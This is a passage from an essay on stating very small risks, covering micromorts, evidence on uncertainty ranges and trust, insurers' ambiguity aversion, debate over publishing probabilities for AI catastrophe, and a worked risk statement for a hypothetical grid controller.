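Micromorts are also poorly suited to disasters that affect many people at once. Suppose a regional blackout has a probability of $10^{-6}$ per year and would kill 50 of the region's five million people. Each resident's risk of dying in it is then $10^{-11}$ per year, or a hundred-thousandth of a micromort. That figure is correct and would reassure almost anyone, but it leaves out that all the deaths would happen together and that millions of people would lose power. Many regulators therefore set a separate limit for accidents that kill large numbers of people.

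### Does a range reduce trust?

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust officials less, as officials often worry it will. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read a figure, such as an unemployment rate, with or without some indication of its uncertainty. Those who saw the uncertainty noticed it and thought the figure less certain. Their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words ("there is some uncertainty around this figure") instead of as a numerical range.

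This is good evidence for stating ranges, but those ranges were for facts that statisticians can measure fairly well. The grid engineers' range spans a factor of nearly 50 and includes the regulator's limit. Readers might reasonably trust an estimate this uncertain less, and it would be odd to call that a failure of communication.

Stating a risk as a range can also change what people do. In Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem, many people prefer bets with known odds, and professionals who price risks behave similarly. Laure Cabantous and colleagues asked American insurers to set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires. Some insurers read that experts agreed on a single probability. Others read that experts agreed only on a range, or that each group of experts had a precise estimate but the estimates differed.

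The insurers charged more when the probability was uncertain. For floods and hurricanes they charged most when the experts disagreed, but for fires they charged more when the experts agreed on a range than when they disagreed. So the same two end points can lead to different decisions, depending on whether the experts agree on the range or disagree within it. W. Kip Viscusi found a related effect among the public, who gave too much weight to the higher of two conflicting estimates.

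The range "between 0.01% and 1%" doesn't fully describe the weight on hypothesis C, because it doesn't show whether the engineers disagree. If every engineer thinks the evidence is compatible with that whole range, the obvious remedy is to gather more evidence. If one is confident of 0.01% and another of 1%, the regulator should hear both arguments, because one engineer may have noticed something the other missed. Averaging the two figures would also hide the disagreement from her.

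### Is it better to give no number?

Some critics would prefer not to use tiny probabilities at all. Zamalloa-Chion doesn't want AI laboratories to produce clever arguments that the chance of doom is $10^{-10}$, or regulators to ask for "fake low probabilities". He thinks caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates when a mistake could be irreversible.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can list all the possible events with advanced AI, which makes the uncertainty deeper than Knightian uncertainty, where such a list is at least possible. Doctors know what liver damage from a new drug would look like and how to count it, but many harms from AI have no such description yet. A probability of "catastrophe" is then a sum over a list with an unknown number of missing entries.

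They propose to lengthen the list deliberately. One team would write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The two groups would repeat this regularly, adding events that no one had previously imagined. The American government already asks insurers for something similar. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

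In the simplest version of Carpenter and colleagues' model, the total loss up to time $t$ is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i,$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of disasters by then and $Z_i$ is the loss from the $i$th. An analyst who uses only past events will underestimate the total if the worst kinds haven't happened yet. Writing scenarios can correct some of this. It can also reduce excessive fear, because a vague dread may look much less probable once someone has to spell out each step.

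The grid shows why the exercise is useful. If nobody had thought of hypothesis C, no method of weighing A against B would have revealed the omission. But even a diligent team can't say how much probability to leave for scenarios it didn't list. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method does not eliminate this ambiguity.

These are strong arguments against giving a bare number, but weaker arguments for using words instead, because missing scenarios can make "low" wrong just as easily as $10^{-7}$. A number also lets readers calculate the risk across many machines, which a word like "low" does not. Even at a harm rate of $10^{-6}$ per system-year, 10,000 independent controllers running for 40 years would have a 33% chance of at least one blackout.

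Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that releases a model has already judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a figure, and that refusing to state one makes it harder for outsiders to object. If an engineer says the weight on C is at most 1%, a critic can ask why it isn't 5%, but the critic has little to argue with if she only calls it "small".

On balance, the number should be public, provided that whoever states it also states the judgements behind it. If nobody can defend a figure even to within a factor of a thousand, an honest range will be too wide to base a decision on. The regulator should then rely on rules that need no probability, such as aviation's requirement that no single failure be catastrophic. Giving the wide range and relying on such rules is better than stating a confident $10^{-6}$, and more informative than calling the risk "low".

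### A statement for the grid controller

A typical press release might say: "The risk from the new controller is one in a million." The engineers could defend this sentence, since the credible bound they calculated is exactly $10^{-6}$. A regulator might take it as next year's probability of a blackout, and a resident might take it as her own chance of being killed. The table sets out a fuller statement that leaves less room for such mistakes. (The details are again hypothetical.)

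| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Event | A regional blackout while the controller is running, in which at least 100,000 customers lose power for an hour or more |
| Unit and period | One controller on one grid, from 1 January to 31 December 2027, assessed before the year begins |
| Bound | At most $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, or about 11 in a million. The lowest figure the engineers consider reasonable is 0.21 in a million. |
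| Kind of bound | An upper probability: the highest average risk under any weighting in the set. It does not limit the harm rate, which is 1,000 in a million per year if hypothesis C is true. |
| Set | Weights of 0.01% to 1% on C, 9.99% on B and the rest on A. The engineers disagree about C. |
| Regulator's limit | One in a million. The controller meets it only if C's weight is below about 0.089%. |
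| Evidence | Fault records from this grid under its previous controller. The new controller has no operating record, and the range for C comes from expert judgement. |
| Left out | The chance that all three hypotheses are wrong or that the calculation contains an error |
| Withdrawal | The statement lapses after any regional blackout, any cascade that the controller's own command starts, any change to its software, or any failure of the system that records blackouts. |

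The bound is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of the $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ used so far because the exact value is slightly above $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$, and an upper limit has to be rounded up. The date of the assessment matters because later observations can raise an upper probability without showing that the original one was wrong.

The first condition for withdrawal is justified even though a single blackout is possible on a safe grid. One blackout would raise C's weight to between 48% and 99%, depending on its starting weight. The probability of another within a year would then be between about 480 and 990 in a million, so even the most optimistic engineer would put the controller far over the limit. Writing the condition down in advance also prevents anyone from dismissing a blackout afterwards as bad luck.

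The regulator can use this table, but most residents won't read it. The obvious short version for them would be "at most about 1 blackout for every 90,000 grids like this one", and it would be wrong. If hypothesis C is true of one such grid, it is presumably true of them all, so 90,000 of them would have either about 90 blackouts in a year or, much more probably, none. A better version keeps the two kinds of probability apart:

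> Our engineers think there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that this controller can set off a chain of failures by itself. If it can, the chance of a regional blackout next year is about 1 in 1,000; otherwise, it is at most about 1 in a million.

This takes three sentences instead of one, and it would need testing on real readers because people often have trouble with conditional statements. But most people can picture 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the two figures that account for nearly all the risk. A resident who finds the first too optimistic also knows what to ask the engineers about.
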